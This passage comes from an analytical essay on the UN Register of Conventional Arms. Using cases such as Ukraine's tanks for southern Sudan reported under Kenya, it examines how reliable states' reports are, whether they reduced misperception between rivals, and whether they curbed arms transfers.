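Ukraine did not correct the destination after the hijacking. Its return for 2008 listed another 33 tanks for Kenya, according to *Azerbaijan purchased 32 APC-70 from Ukraine* (2009), a news item on the site PanARMENIAN.Net. The number matches the *Faina*'s cargo. Pirates still held the ship at the end of 2008, so its tanks had reached neither Kenya nor southern Sudan. The ship docked in Mombasa in February 2009, and foreign diplomats said the arms were meant for southern Sudan, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian ship 'MV Faina' laden with tanks and freed by Somali pirates*.

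The false destination also got into SIPRI's data, the main independent source. VOA (2009), reporting on SIPRI's new data in April, said that Kenya had received 110 T-72s in 2007 and 2008, the sum of Ukraine's two entries. By February 2011 SIPRI's *Ukrainian Arms Supplies to Sub-Saharan Africa* (2011) gave the recipient as "Kenya (or Southern Sudan)", and late that year SIPRI's study of the region replaced Kenya with South Sudan in its list of Ukraine's customers. SIPRI is supposed to catch errors in government reports, but it took more than two years to correct this one.

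### Deliveries to Sudan and Saudi Arabia

Northern Sudan was also rearming, on a larger scale and more openly. At a parade in Khartoum in December 2007, the army showed at least three armoured vehicles with a new gun turret, the Cobra, which Slovak companies had developed with a Belarusian repair plant. A European Union embargo banned supplying arms to Sudan, directly or indirectly. Slovakia had licensed exports of the turrets to Belarus's defence ministry in 2001 and 2002, on condition that they were not re-exported.

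Belarus reported to the register that it had delivered two armoured vehicles with Cobra turrets to Sudan in 2007. The vehicles were a different model from those in the parade, so the entry isn't proof, but the Small Arms Survey treats it as some evidence that the turrets in the parade came through Belarus. The entry counts against the selective-reporting argument, because Belarus, which is not known for openness, volunteered embarrassing details of a delivery to a government that was fighting a war in Darfur. However, Belarus had no legal reason to hide the sale, since the EU's embargo did not bind it and the UN's applied only to Darfur.

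More transparent exporters appear to have omitted weapons sold to Saudi Arabia, which has never reported to the register itself and which intervened in Yemen in March 2015 with American and British weapons. The United States reported delivering 36 M-ATV armoured vehicles to Saudi Arabia in 2015. Aude Fleurant, who ran SIPRI's arms programme, wrote for the Forum on the Arms Trade that other sources pointed to many more in 2014 or 2015, and that her team did not know why the report left them out. SIPRI found in September 2015 that Britain had never reported any of the Storm Shadow cruise missiles it sold to Saudi Arabia, although the manufacturer had publicly confirmed deliveries in 2013.

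| Delivery | Exporter's report | Importer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, Ukraine to southern Sudan, 2007 | 77, listed under Kenya | Nil return from Kenya |
| Tanks, Ukraine to southern Sudan, 2008 | 33, listed under Kenya | None from Kenya |
| Armoured vehicles, Belarus to Sudan, 2007 | 2 | Not established |
| Armoured vehicles, United States to Saudi Arabia, 2015 | 36, probably too few | None |
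| Cruise missiles, Britain to Saudi Arabia, 2013 | None | None |

Exporters disclosed at least some of the weapons in four of the five cases in the table. They named the real recipient in only two, and no importer is known to have acknowledged anything. The claim that worrying transfers never appear in the register is therefore wrong for these cases, but a reader who relied on the register would have misjudged most of them.

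The British omission is the most likely to have been deliberate, since governments are often secretive about missile stocks. But the manufacturer confirmed the sale publicly, so leaving it out did little to hide it. Britain also failed to report three frigates for Oman over two years and a patrol ship it delivered to Ireland in 2014. Since Britain omitted harmless deliveries like the Irish ship as well as controversial ones, carelessness explains at least part of the pattern.

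SIPRI's study of sub-Saharan Africa provides a broader test because it covered every delivery to the region that exporters reported for 2005–2009. Exporters listed 296 tanks, and Ukraine's 110 for "Kenya" would make up more than a third of them. In 30 cases both the exporter and the importer filed a report. The importer reported no imports in 16 of those cases and gave figures that did not match in another seven, so the two sides agreed in at most seven. For 2009, exporters named 18 recipients in the region, of which only South Africa had reported. It listed one of its three suppliers and gave a different number of weapons.

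In a region with several wars, exporters disclosed a good deal and importers almost nothing. The study can't count deliveries that neither side reported, and the worst cases would be among those. But most governments in the region filed nothing, whatever they had bought, so the missing import reports were not limited to worrying deliveries. Eleven governments had never reported, although every UN member in the region had voted for the register in 1991.

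This suggests that selection comes more from which states report than from which deliveries a reporting state leaves out. For 2017, Wezeman counted reports from 36 of 47 European states, one of 15 in the Middle East and one of 54 in Africa. Weapons sent to war zones tend to go to governments that don't report, so worrying imports are missing more often even if no official deliberately hides them.

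### Weapons the register does not ask about

Ukraine left some of southern Sudan's weapons out of its reports. The second ship carried 15 anti-aircraft guns that appear in its shipping papers but not in Ukraine's returns. Omitting them broke no rule, because they fire 23 mm shells and the register's artillery category started at 75 mm (100 mm until 2003). Yet according to Small Arms Survey, the SPLA's top priority was better air defence, because the north had an air force.

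Several other kinds of worrying transfer also fall outside the register's categories. North Korea has sent Russia artillery shells, which fit none of the seven categories, as well as ballistic missiles, which belong in the missile category. The register also excludes surface-to-air missiles, except for portable ones, which have counted in the missile category since 2003. Radio Tamazuj's *Global watchdog names South Sudan among countries supporting RSF* relays an allegation that Chinese air-defence systems delivered to Chad ended up with the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Even if China and Chad had both reported fully, a system armed only with larger surface-to-air missiles would not have appeared.

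Some worrying transfers may also fall outside what the register was designed to record. Small Arms Survey (2014) found that most weapons seemed to reach Sudan through exports that the supplying governments had approved, and that some then went on to Darfur in breach of the UN embargo. The imports were legal and reportable, but the register covers only transfers across borders, so it would not show the later movement within Sudan. It also covers transfers between governments, whereas Darfur's rebels carried weapons that investigators traced to the state arsenals of Libya and Chad.

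The General Assembly could close a gap such as the one for air-defence systems by changing a definition, as it did for armed drones. Concealment needs a different remedy, because a new definition would not have stopped Ukraine from reporting Kenya as the destination of arms bound for southern Sudan.

### Silence as a warning sign

The register could work even if guilty states said nothing, according to an argument from economics. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981 to explain why sellers reveal the quality of their goods. If sellers can prove how good their products are but can't lie about them, those with the best goods will disclose their quality. Buyers will then think less of the sellers who haven't, so the best of those will disclose too. In the end only the seller of the worst goods has any reason to stay silent, so buyers should treat silence as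 a sign of poor quality.

The same reasoning applies to arms. Suppose five states have imported 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 tanks, and each wants its neighbours to think it imported few.

1. If nobody reports, the neighbours assume the average, which is 20. The states with 0 and 10 tanks can do better by reporting, so they do.
2. The three silent states now average 30, and the one with 20 reports.
3. The last two average 35, so the one with 30 reports.
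4. Only the state with 40 tanks is still silent, and everyone can work out why.

If the register worked like this, it would not depend on Saudi Arabia's cooperation, because the country's neighbours could treat an empty return as an admission of large imports.

The argument depends on conditions that the register doesn't meet. Reports have to be true, and Kenya's nil return was at best misleading. Every state has to want to look lightly armed, but some would rather leave a rival uncertain or afraid. Reporting also has to take so little effort that a state with nothing to hide has no reason to stay silent. This last condition is far from met, because many such states lack the staff to report or see no point in it.

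The more innocent states fail to report, the less a missing report reveals about whether a state is hiding a transfer. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose 10 of 100 states are hiding a transfer, and nine of those 10 file no report. If 60% of the 90 innocent states, or 54, also file none, then 63 states are silent and nine of them, about 14%, are hiding a transfer. That is only slightly above the 10% chance an observer would assign without knowing whether a state had reported. If only 10% of the innocent states are silent, the chance that a silent state is hiding a transfer rises to nine in 18, or 50%.

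Silence has become a weaker sign of a hidden transfer as fewer states report. In the register's best year, roughly 35% of UN members did not report. If guilty states made up 10% of the membership and 90% of them stayed silent, as in the example, they would have accounted for 9 of those 35 percentage points, and a silent state would have had a 26% chance of hiding a transfer. In 2021, when 79% of members filed nothing, the chance would have been 11%. It would have fallen because more innocent states were silent, even if guilty states were no better at hiding.

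Luxembourg's nil return reveals little about Luxembourg, but it is still useful, because when states with nothing to hide report, those that don't report stand out more. The effect is strongest among states that people would compare with one another. A European government that doesn't report is now conspicuous, but in Africa and the Middle East hardly any governments report. A missing report is therefore least informative in some of the regions where a warning would be most useful.

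Defenders of the register can reply that suppliers can disclose a state's purchases even if the state doesn't report them. The cases partly support this. Belarus disclosed what Sudan was buying. A Kenyan newspaper used Ukraine's report to tell its readers about 40,000 rifles that their government refused to discuss. Half of the exporters' entries for 2017 were for transfers to countries that had not reported.

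How far the reply succeeds depends on how often suppliers report the worrying deliveries in particular. In the earlier example, nine of the 63 silent states were hiding a transfer. If suppliers report 85% of hidden transfers, they will expose 7.65 of the nine on average, leaving 1.35 among the 54 innocent states. The chance that a silent state is hiding something when no supplier has reported a transfer to it would then be 1.35 in 55.35, or about 2%, so the absence of a supplier's report would be reassuring. If suppliers report only 20% of hidden transfers, 7.2 guilty states remain unexposed on average, and the chance is about 12%, slightly more than if the register did not exist.

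How often worrying deliveries went unreported is unknown, and it surely varied with the supplier's motives. Ukraine sold arms to Africa mainly for the money, according to SIPRI, and could report the sales as long as it named a false destination. A supplier that is breaking an embargo has the same reason as its customer to keep quiet, so neither exposes the other. Even the risk of exposure does not always keep a government honest. Kenya told the UN that it had imported nothing after Ukraine had already reported exporting 77 tanks to Kenya.

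## Whether reports reduced misperception between rivals

Even an accurate report of an important delivery builds confidence only if it changes what a worried government thinks. The register's supporters expected reports to do this, because they believed governments often arm after wrongly judging a neighbour to be stronger or more hostile than it is. *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Kervers, 1998) traced the idea to the 1975 Helsinki Document, in which European and North American governments hoped to reduce "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities". Kervers expected openness to correct such mistakes, after which governments might see that they could be safe with fewer weapons.

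### How a report could calm a rival

Suppose state B fears state A, and A files a report. The report can reduce B's fear only if it contains information new to B, is credible to B, reaches the officials who assess threats, and shows that A is weaker or more restrained than B feared.

Chalmers and Greene (1999), in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, found that Iran's early reports always exactly matched what its suppliers had already submitted, so readers learned only that Iran was willing to file. Pakistan's report on 1997 deliveries was more useful because it listed eight missiles or launchers from China, which did not report that year. Indian officials could therefore read about the delivery in the register, though Indian intelligence may well have known already.

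Belief is harder to earn, since nobody inspects anything and a report can be as misleading as Ukraine's entry for Kenya.

The figures also have to reach the people who judge how dangerous A is. *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Wezeman, 2003) pointed out that a foreign ministry may file the report using numbers from customs or the defence ministry, which it does not control. In B's capital, the diplomats who follow the register may not be the analysts who count A's tanks. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) found that a government's own institutions can degrade the messages it sends to other states. It compared India's signalling before and after the country reformed its institutions in the mid-1960s, using sources from six countries on its negotiations with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965. The study did not cover the register, but arms figures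 that pass through several agencies could be degraded in the same way.

Finally, the contents have to be less alarming than B expected, and a single report can contain both reassuring and worrying entries. Malaysia's report for 2021 listed six attack helicopters from the United States and gave the exact type, which SIPRI describes as having known and limited capabilities. It also listed 48 "surface-to-surface" missiles from Norway. SIPRI inferred from other public sources that these were probably Naval Strike Missiles, advanced long-range weapons that can hit ships and targets on land. A neighbour that read the report carefully could have become less worried about the helicopters but more worried about the safety of its own navy.

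### What evaluators concluded, and from what evidence

According to Kervers, a Dutch diplomat in the 1997 expert group, all but one or two members called the register "a success". He says the group's main findings were that more than 90 governments were reporting consistently, their reports covered most of the trade in the seven categories, more of them named the models they had bought or sold, and more added information on holdings and national production.

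All of this concerns reporting. To find out whether the register reduced misperception, the experts would have had to ask what governments believed about their rivals before and after reading it, and nothing in Kervers's account suggests that they did. Kervers also had an interest in the answer because he belonged to the group and supported expanding the register, although he was open about the experts who disagreed.

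Some experts opposed making holdings and national production a full part of the register because they thought disclosure would endanger their countries. Kervers says that they questioned the underlying idea that openness increases security, and that the objections came mainly from the non-Western nuclear powers and members of the Non-Aligned Movement. Chalmers and Greene name China, India and Israel, which all had serious disputes with neighbours, among the governments that were not ready to accept the expansion. Kervers thought such governments needed convincing and pointed to Europe's experience, but that experience may not persuade a government that expects its neighbour to use the figures for targeting.

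In private, the experts seem to have been less positive. Wezeman, citing conversations with members of the expert groups in June 2000, reported that most participants in the groups' discussions took a critical view. The two accounts could both be accurate. They may describe different people, since the UN appoints a new group each time, and an expert could also be pleased that so many states had accepted the register but doubt that it reassured anyone.

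Wezeman concluded that in its first ten years the register had neither supplied the data that confidence-building needs nor done much to encourage other confidence-building measures. He based this mostly on the contents of the reports, so he too had no direct evidence of what governments thought. His findings are therefore better evidence that the register could not have done much than that it did nothing.

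Chalmers and Greene were more favourable. They argued that official figures gave governments a legitimate basis for consultations, and that the register had helped to promote security dialogues "in East Asia, the Americas and elsewhere". They also noted that the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms exports, used information exchanges based on the register in its consultations. But they described no particular meeting and named no government that had changed its mind. The Wassenaar talks also provide less evidence about rivals, because they mainly bring together countries that sell arms, while the register was supposed to reassure countries that fear each other.

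The UN has made the boldest claims. In a foreword to the 2003 expert group's report, the Secretary-General wrote that the register "plays an important confidence-building role" by discouraging excessive accumulations of arms. UNODA's website says that "transparency builds trust". Neither gives an example. UNODA's *Assessing the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2009) is more informative about which fears the register could address. It explains that the register dates from a time when people had long seen war between states as the main threat, and that it concentrates on weapons typically used to attack across borders. The register would therefore do little to reassure a government that worries mostly about rebels or a coup.

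South East Asia looks like a good place to test whether reporting reduces misperception, because reporting there was once unusually thorough. A SIPRI volume on openness in the region, from the register's first years, was not set up to test the security benefits of well-designed openness. It treated them as a core principle, which it called a "belief". For a 2024 study, SIPRI obtained views from officials in Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, who spoke anonymously about the practical difficulties of reporting. The study argues that consistent reporting may earn a state more trust, but it does not measure whether any neighbour became more trusting.

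Even if the study had measured a rise in trust in Southeast Asia, it would have been hard to attribute to the register. The region has few conflicts between its own states, and it has a working regional organisation, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which exists partly to prevent them. The SIPRI study places the serious tensions outside the region, above all with China over the South China Sea. The relevant question is therefore whether Chinese planners think differently about Viet Nam or the Philippines because of what those countries have reported, and nobody in the study could answer it.

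### Looking for governments that used the data

Kervers, Chalmers and Greene, and SIPRI's 2024 study all argue that the register is valuable, but none of them gives a case of a defence ministry lowering its estimate of a rival after reading a report, which would be the best evidence. The closest to a documented use of the register is the confidential talks that followed the hijacking of Ukraine's tanks, but they dealt with where the weapons had gone and did not reassure anybody.

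The clearest reaction to a rival's entry in these evaluations was China's decision to stop reporting, which made matters worse. In 1997 China protested that American arms deliveries to Taiwan were not transfers between sovereign states, and asked the UN to leave them out of future reports. The next year the United States reported deliveries to Taiwan again, listing 30 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles in a footnote. China stopped reporting in protest, and Wezeman found that it was still not reporting in 2003.

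China's complaint was about Taiwan's status, and Chalmers and Greene stress that it wasn't objecting to the amount of detail the register asked for. Beijing had evidently read the American report, and it responded by no longer reporting its own imports and exports. France's report, by contrast, had mentioned none of the estimated 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates it delivered to Taiwan in 1997, which made up 62% of its arms exports that year.

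The register has worked especially badly for the rivalry between China and Taiwan, although Wezeman thought that openness about arms could greatly relieve the tension between them. Taiwan cannot report because it is not a member of the UN. Chalmers and Greene called the Taiwan Strait one of the main places where a war might start, but they still advised suppliers to leave Taiwan out of their reports if that was needed to bring China back to the register, and to publish the figures elsewhere.

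The register may have corrected some misperceptions despite the lack of success stories, because such cases are hard to document. Governments keep threat assessments secret. Analysts usually combine register entries with satellite images and reports from military attachés, and may not record which source settled a question. Diplomats who raise a neighbour's figures in private talks have promised not to publish what was said. Few ministers want to admit that they exaggerated a threat, especially if they used it to obtain funding for tanks.

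So the public record would look much the same whether a few ministries had quietly revised their estimates or none had consulted the register. Large effects should be easier to see, because a government that dropped a fighter order in response to the register would probably have had to explain the change to parliament, the manufacturer or the air force. The lack of any such explanation is therefore stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. Archives might eventually provide more evidence. Britain, for example, now releases most government records after 20 years, although it can withhold intelligence files.

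### What rivals already knew

Sceptics argue that the reports could not have changed much because their main readers already had better information. Wezeman wrote that most of the data was available from other open sources, often in more detail. SIPRI likewise wrote in a 2024 study that the numbers and types of major arms that states trade rarely stay secret for long. A government with satellites and spies presumably knows more than SIPRI does. Some Chinese and Russian entries contained previously unpublished facts, but the intelligence services of worried neighbours may already have known them.

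This objection is weaker for poor states than for rich ones. A government with few analysts might learn much from a free public list, and Wezeman credits the register with providing information on Angola's imports, which other sources had covered poorly. But most of Angola's neighbours seldom reported, so they could learn about each other mainly from suppliers' reports.

An official figure is also easier to raise with a rival than one from intelligence. If B's ambassador says that A has bought 40 fighters and cites an intelligence source, A can deny it, and B may have exposed the source. If A has declared the 40 fighters to the UN, the two can discuss what the fighters are for. Wezeman considered this the main advantage of the register's data, though he thought it had shrunk as governments published more elsewhere. SIPRI's 2024 study still calls official data a "more solid basis" for talks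 between states. But the register does not include any such talks. Wezeman found that UN staff could ask a government about obvious mistakes in filling in the form. He proposed an annual discussion of the data by the General Assembly or the Security Council, and a power to demand explanations when figures differ.

The figures can also mislead a reader who has no other information. Greece and Turkey, rival neighbours within NATO, reported the largest tank imports of the register's first decade.

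| | Tanks imported, as reported to the register | Tanks held, 1991 | Tanks held, 1996 | Change in holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 897 | 1,879 | 1,735 | −144 |
| Turkey | 966 | 3,783 | 4,280 | +497 |

Wezeman took the figures for tanks held from *The Military Balance*, an annual survey by a London think tank. A Turkish officer who relied on the register would have seen nearly 900 tanks arriving in Greece and no sign that the Greek army was getting smaller. A Greek officer would have thought Turkey's expansion almost twice as large as it was. The register did not cause either army to buy tanks, but in this case an honest report of imports, read alone, could have increased the misperception. (The newer tanks may have been better than those they replaced, so Greece's army did not necessarily become weaker.)

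Missing details have a similar effect. A report of one "warship" could have meant a 750-tonne landing ship or a 45,000-tonne aircraft carrier. Wezeman identified at least 85 of the 192 entries for 2001 as second-hand equipment, but only one entry, from Jordan, described the weapons as used.

Wezeman also rated kinds of information by how much they help to build confidence. He considered it necessary for states to exchange data on the weapons they hold, the exact models, where their forces are, and their military doctrine and policy. He rated importers' reports as useful but not necessary, and exporters' reports as neither. Most of the register's coverage comes from exporters, so by his rating it is irrelevant to building confidence. That seems too harsh, because when Saudi Arabia files nothing, its suppliers' reports are the only official figures its neighbours will get. But he was surely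 right that a list of deliveries shows little about what an army is preparing to do.

Iraq is the most awkward example for the register, because its invasion of Kuwait led to the register's creation. During the 1980s Iraq bought weapons from both sides of the Cold War. According to Wezeman, its suppliers and neighbours, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, saw the build-up as a stabilising counterweight to revolutionary Iran, and the two Gulf states paid for some of the shipments. Kuwait misjudged what Saddam Hussein would do with his army, and a complete register in 1985 would have told it about a build-up it already knew of.

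### How much an unchecked report should change a rival's mind

An example shows why belief matters so much. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is preparing an attack. A then reports few arms imports. B estimates that 90% of peaceful states would file such a report, and that 70% of aggressive states would too, because they lie or because their weapons don't come from abroad.

1. Out of 100 cases like this one, 30 involve an aggressive state, and 21 of those (70%) file a modest report.
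2. The other 70 involve a peaceful state, and 63 of those (90%) file a modest report.
3. That makes 84 modest reports, 21 of them from aggressive states. B's suspicion should therefore fall to 21/84, or 25%.

A drop in suspicion from 30% to 25% is unlikely to change a state's defence budget. Suppose that checks catch most of the false reports, so that only 20% of aggressive states can still present a modest one. Six aggressive states then pass, along with the same 63 peaceful ones, and B's suspicion falls to 6/69, or about 9%. The same report from A lowers B's suspicion more in this case because an aggressive state would have had trouble producing it.

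If B's spies had already counted A's imports, B would learn nothing new from the report, and its suspicion would stay at 30%. Unchecked reports are also least persuasive where distrust is deepest and reassurance is most needed. If B starts out 70% sure that A is planning an attack, an unchecked report of modest imports lowers this only to 64%, while a checked one lowers it to 34%.

A long record of reporting lowers suspicion less than the same number of independent pieces of evidence would, because a government that can file one misleading report can file five. Five modest reports in a row would cut B's suspicion from 30% to about 11% if they were independent, so the actual drop would be smaller. Singapore had reported for 29 of the register's first 31 years by late 2023, but its neighbours learned much less about its intentions from the twenty-ninth report than from the first few.

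The example also shows that inspectors would need to check domestic arms production as well as imports. Kervers wrote that a nil return demonstrates that no destabilising accumulation is taking place, but this holds only for a state that depends on imports. If most aggressive states that report modest imports are arming themselves from their own factories, even thorough checks of the import figures won't bring the 70% down to 20%, because those figures are already accurate.

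### The Vienna Document

European states, the United States and Canada have a system much closer to the checked version. They adopted the Vienna Document, now an OSCE agreement, in 1990 and have revised it several times. Under it, they exchange information every year about their armed forces, including their units, peacetime bases and major weapons. Wezeman points out that in the OSCE's annual exchange states report the weapons they have acquired, those they have removed and the resulting total. With those figures, a Turkish officer could have seen that Greece was replacing old tanks.

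| | UN register | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Voluntary | Politically binding |
| Main subject | Weapons that crossed a border last year | Forces and weapons a state has now |
| Location of forces | Not requested | Peacetime location of units |
| Checks | None | Inspections and visits to units |
| Follow-up | No regular discussion of the data | Annual meeting, and a right to ask about unusual activity |

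Each state must accept up to three inspections a year, in which foreign officers look over an area for military activity. It must also accept visits to check reported units against the declared figures, and announce large exercises at least 42 days in advance. These rules address a fear that the register does not, which is that the tanks a neighbour has owned for years are moving towards the border.

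States are free to give the UN data on the deployment of their forces. In 1993 Finland and Sweden sent the register deployment data that they normally shared only within the OSCE's predecessor, but few other states did the same.

The Vienna Document is better designed to reduce misperception than the Register, but its record does not prove that inspections lead to peace. Its members adopted it as the Cold War was ending, when they were already becoming less afraid of each other, so some of its success may be a result of that growing trust. It also could not stop a government that had decided to attack. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used the document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops gathering near its border. Russia did not provide one and invaded less than two weeks later.

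The request was still informative, because when peaceful states are expected to answer, a refusal is a reason for alarm. Ignoring the register is much less revealing, since more than half of the UN's members do the same. But better information could not have reduced the danger in 2022 by correcting exaggerated fears, because Ukraine was not overestimating Russia's hostility. The League of Nations' yearbooks on armaments had the same limit. The League published the last one in the summer of 1940, as the German army was overrunning France, according to World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe*.

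### When openness helps and when it harms

Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, studied transparency in two other settings, crisis diplomacy in nineteenth-century Europe and several UN peacekeeping missions. He defines transparency as what adversaries know about each other's intentions, capabilities and actions. He found that it sometimes promotes peace, sometimes fails and sometimes makes things worse. According to the Kroc Institute's summary, *Political scientist writes new book on information as a tool for peace*, he concluded that transparency "falls short of being an elixir of peace".

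One of his successes comes from Cambodia, where the UN organised an election in the early 1990s after more than 20 years of war. Some voters had heard that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. UN staff used radio broadcasts and other teaching to convince people that the ballot was secret, and turnout reached 90%. They had identified a specific false belief and took the correction to the people who held it, who could not easily check the truth themselves. The register's staff, by contrast, publish a table and leave others to find it, and the readers who matter are defence ministries, which have plenty of other sources.

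In another of Lindley's cases, information kept the peace by deterrence, an effect the register's founders did not have in mind. At the Congress of Vienna, Russia backed Prussia's claim to Saxony, and by December 1814 there was talk of war. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty to oppose Russia and Prussia. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, revealed it to the tsar the next day, and Russia then forced Prussia to back down. The news is unlikely to have reassured the tsar, but it showed him his opponents' strength and determination. Reports of heavy arms purchases might likewise deter an attack, but a state that relied on this effect would have a reason to buy more weapons and advertise them.

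The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord are more sceptical about openness in a crisis. Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* describes their study of seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four led to war. Finel and Lord argued that an open society can produce so many conflicting statements that its opponent cannot tell which reflect official policy, and that belligerent remarks tend to get the most attention.

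The figure of four wars in seven crises depends on the choice of crises, and it would need comparison with similar crises between secretive states. The argument also has limited bearing on the register, because a table of last year's deliveries, published months later, is unlikely to overwhelm anyone during a crisis.

Lord warns of a more relevant danger in later work quoted in FAS's *The Limits of Transparency*: information about military capabilities "may show vulnerability and encourage aggression by the strong against the weak". She adds that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, which disclosure cannot resolve. A report showing few tanks may calm a frightened neighbour but encourage a greedy one to attack. A peaceful but weak state may therefore have a good reason not to report, but its silence will look suspicious to a neighbour that was only frightened.

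In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make this problem central to their explanation. They argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but that this monitoring can also reveal enough to threaten the state's security. When no level of monitoring can show compliance without creating that threat, in their account, states keep arming even though both sides would be better off if they stopped. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, when inspectors were searching for its weapons programmes.

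The register largely avoids this danger because it reveals very little, but for the same reason it offers little assurance. For example, the missile category covers some of the weapons that neighbours fear most, but governments withhold numbers or types in this category more often than in any other.

The earlier example shows how hard it is to have both. Suppose B will stop arming only if its estimate of the chance that A is aggressive falls from 30% to below 10%. Then fewer than about 23% of aggressive states must pass the checks with a modest report. Inspectors could probably achieve that only by visiting A's bases and factories, where they would also learn where A keeps its aircraft and which runways it depends on. A might refuse even if it did not intend to attack anyone, and B would then have to decide whether A was an aggressor or another frightened state.

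## Whether states bought or sold fewer arms

No published evaluation of the register identifies an order that a government cancelled, or a sale that it refused, because of something in the reports. Wezeman reviewed the register's first ten years and concluded that it had not helped reduce arms transfers. He could not know what states would have bought without it, so his conclusion rests on the absence of any visible effect.

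Reporting could lead states to buy or sell fewer arms by making buyers feel less threatened, making sellers fear exposure, or prompting other states to object to a build-up.

### Buyers that feel less threatened

No state is known to have cancelled an arms order because of a neighbour's report to the Register. If one had, there should be a record of it, since cancelled orders and the reasons for them are usually documented. In 1998, for example, Thailand gave up eight F/A-18 fighters it had ordered from the United States because the Asian financial crisis had wrecked its budget. The lack of a similar case involving the Register is unsurprising, given how little sign there is that reports changed what rivals thought of each other.

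Pairs of rivals provide weaker evidence. India and Pakistan both reported regularly until Pakistan stopped after its report for 2015. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) still attributes India's imports to its tensions with Pakistan and China, and both India and Pakistan used imported weapons when they fought briefly in May 2025. Two decades of reporting by both countries did not end the competition, though they may have bought less than they would have without it. Pakistan's imports rose by 66% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, but the end of its reporting can't explain the increase, because it had stopped before either period began.

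The figures for Algeria and Morocco, whose mutual tensions are a major reason for their arms imports, are harder to interpret. Between the same two periods, Morocco's imports rose by 12% and Algeria's fell by 78%. Algeria's fall looks like restraint, but the country is often secretive about what it buys, and George and colleagues mention several unverified reports of deals with Russia that, if true, would make their estimate of its imports too low. Morocco's planners face the same uncertainty, so even a real fall might not reassure them.

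### Sellers that fear exposure

If fear of exposure restrained sellers, there should be governments that refused deals because they would have had to declare them, or that withdrew licences after critics cited their reports. Sales might also have shifted towards suppliers that don't report.

A British court case comes close to showing that public exposure can restrain arms sales, but the exposure did not come from the register. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia, because it had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes in Yemen broke humanitarian law. The government stopped granting new licences for weapons that might be used in Yemen, then resumed in July 2020 after a new assessment. The case concerned what the Saudi air force had bombed. Britain was already widely known to be a supplier, and its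 reports to the UN had left out its Storm Shadow missiles.

Many arms sales continue in public view. Israel's imports rose by 12% between 2016–20 and 2021–25 despite growing concern in some states about civilian deaths in Gaza, and the United States and Germany supplied 99% of them in the later period. The United Arab Emirates also remained a major customer for European and American arms, although people in the supplier states questioned its role in the wars in Sudan and Yemen. Critics in the supplier states knew about the sales but lacked the votes or the legal grounds to stop them.

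George and colleagues report that some buyers also grew reluctant to purchase Israeli arms because of the deaths in Gaza, yet Israel's exports rose by 56%, helped by strong demand for air defence systems. This suggests governments may accept some embarrassment to get weapons they badly want.

Fear of exposure can restrain arms sellers only if hiding a sale is harder than giving it up. Ukraine reported tanks bound for southern Sudan as exports to Kenya, and because the register is voluntary, an exporter can also leave a sale out of its report.

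### Objections from other states

The General Assembly wanted to prevent an "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms". Before the UN could act on reports of one, somebody would have to decide that it was excessive, and governments have never agreed on a threshold.

Wezeman explains why the number of weapons alone doesn't determine how destabilising they are. In West Africa, 10,000 rifles can be very destabilising if they go to an aggressive neighbour with links to rebels across the border, while 100,000 would hardly matter between India and Pakistan. During the Cold War, the Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery than NATO, but NATO did not consider this excessively destabilising because it thought its own weapons were better and its forces better organised.

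European governments avoided the problem in their 1990 treaty on conventional forces by negotiating specific limits, such as 20,000 tanks for each of the two blocs. They knew who the opponents were, and they counted the tanks that armies held, whether imported or made at home. A worldwide rule based only on imports would produce odd results. If the UN had called a meeting whenever a state imported more than 300 tanks in two years, Greece would have triggered one in the early 1990s, when its tank fleet was shrinking, but a country that built as many tanks itself would not have.

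The register also requires no follow-up when a report alarms other states. The importing state does not have to explain what the weapons are for, and its neighbours are not entitled to a meeting. They can protest through ordinary diplomacy, as they could before the register existed. China did so over the American entries listing arms exports to Taiwan, but the United States continued to deliver weapons.

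After the Gulf War, the five permanent members of the Security Council, then the obvious group to restrain the arms trade, began talks on limiting their own sales, particularly to the Middle East. They agreed on guidelines in October 1991. The talks collapsed after the United States announced in September 1992 that it would sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan and China stopped attending.

The Arms Trade Treaty gives its members firmer grounds for objecting because it prohibits some exports and requires governments to assess the risks of others. But according to a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the treaty's formal process has done little to advance its purpose, despite serious concerns about some members' transfers into war zones.

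### Building at home instead

A state can import fewer weapons without acquiring fewer, because it can build them itself. Suppose a state planned to import 100 tanks, but its suppliers backed out for fear of bad publicity. If it builds 100 tanks instead, its reported imports will be 100 lower than planned, but its neighbours will face just as many tanks.

Several of the largest recent falls in arms imports coincided with growing domestic production. Between 2016–20 and 2021–25, China's imports fell by 72% as it continued to expand its own arms production, and South Korea's fell by 54%, partly for the same reason. Calculated from the shares of world imports in George and colleagues, these two falls account for roughly 70% of the decline in Asia and Oceania. India's imports fell by only 4%, also partly because it makes more of its own weapons. Its latest plans include buying up to 140 combat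 aircraft from France.

Imports can also be a poor measure of what a country can do in a war. Iran received just 0.2% of the Middle East's arms imports in 2021–25. When Iran and Israel attacked each other in 2025, Iran mostly fired missiles it had made itself.

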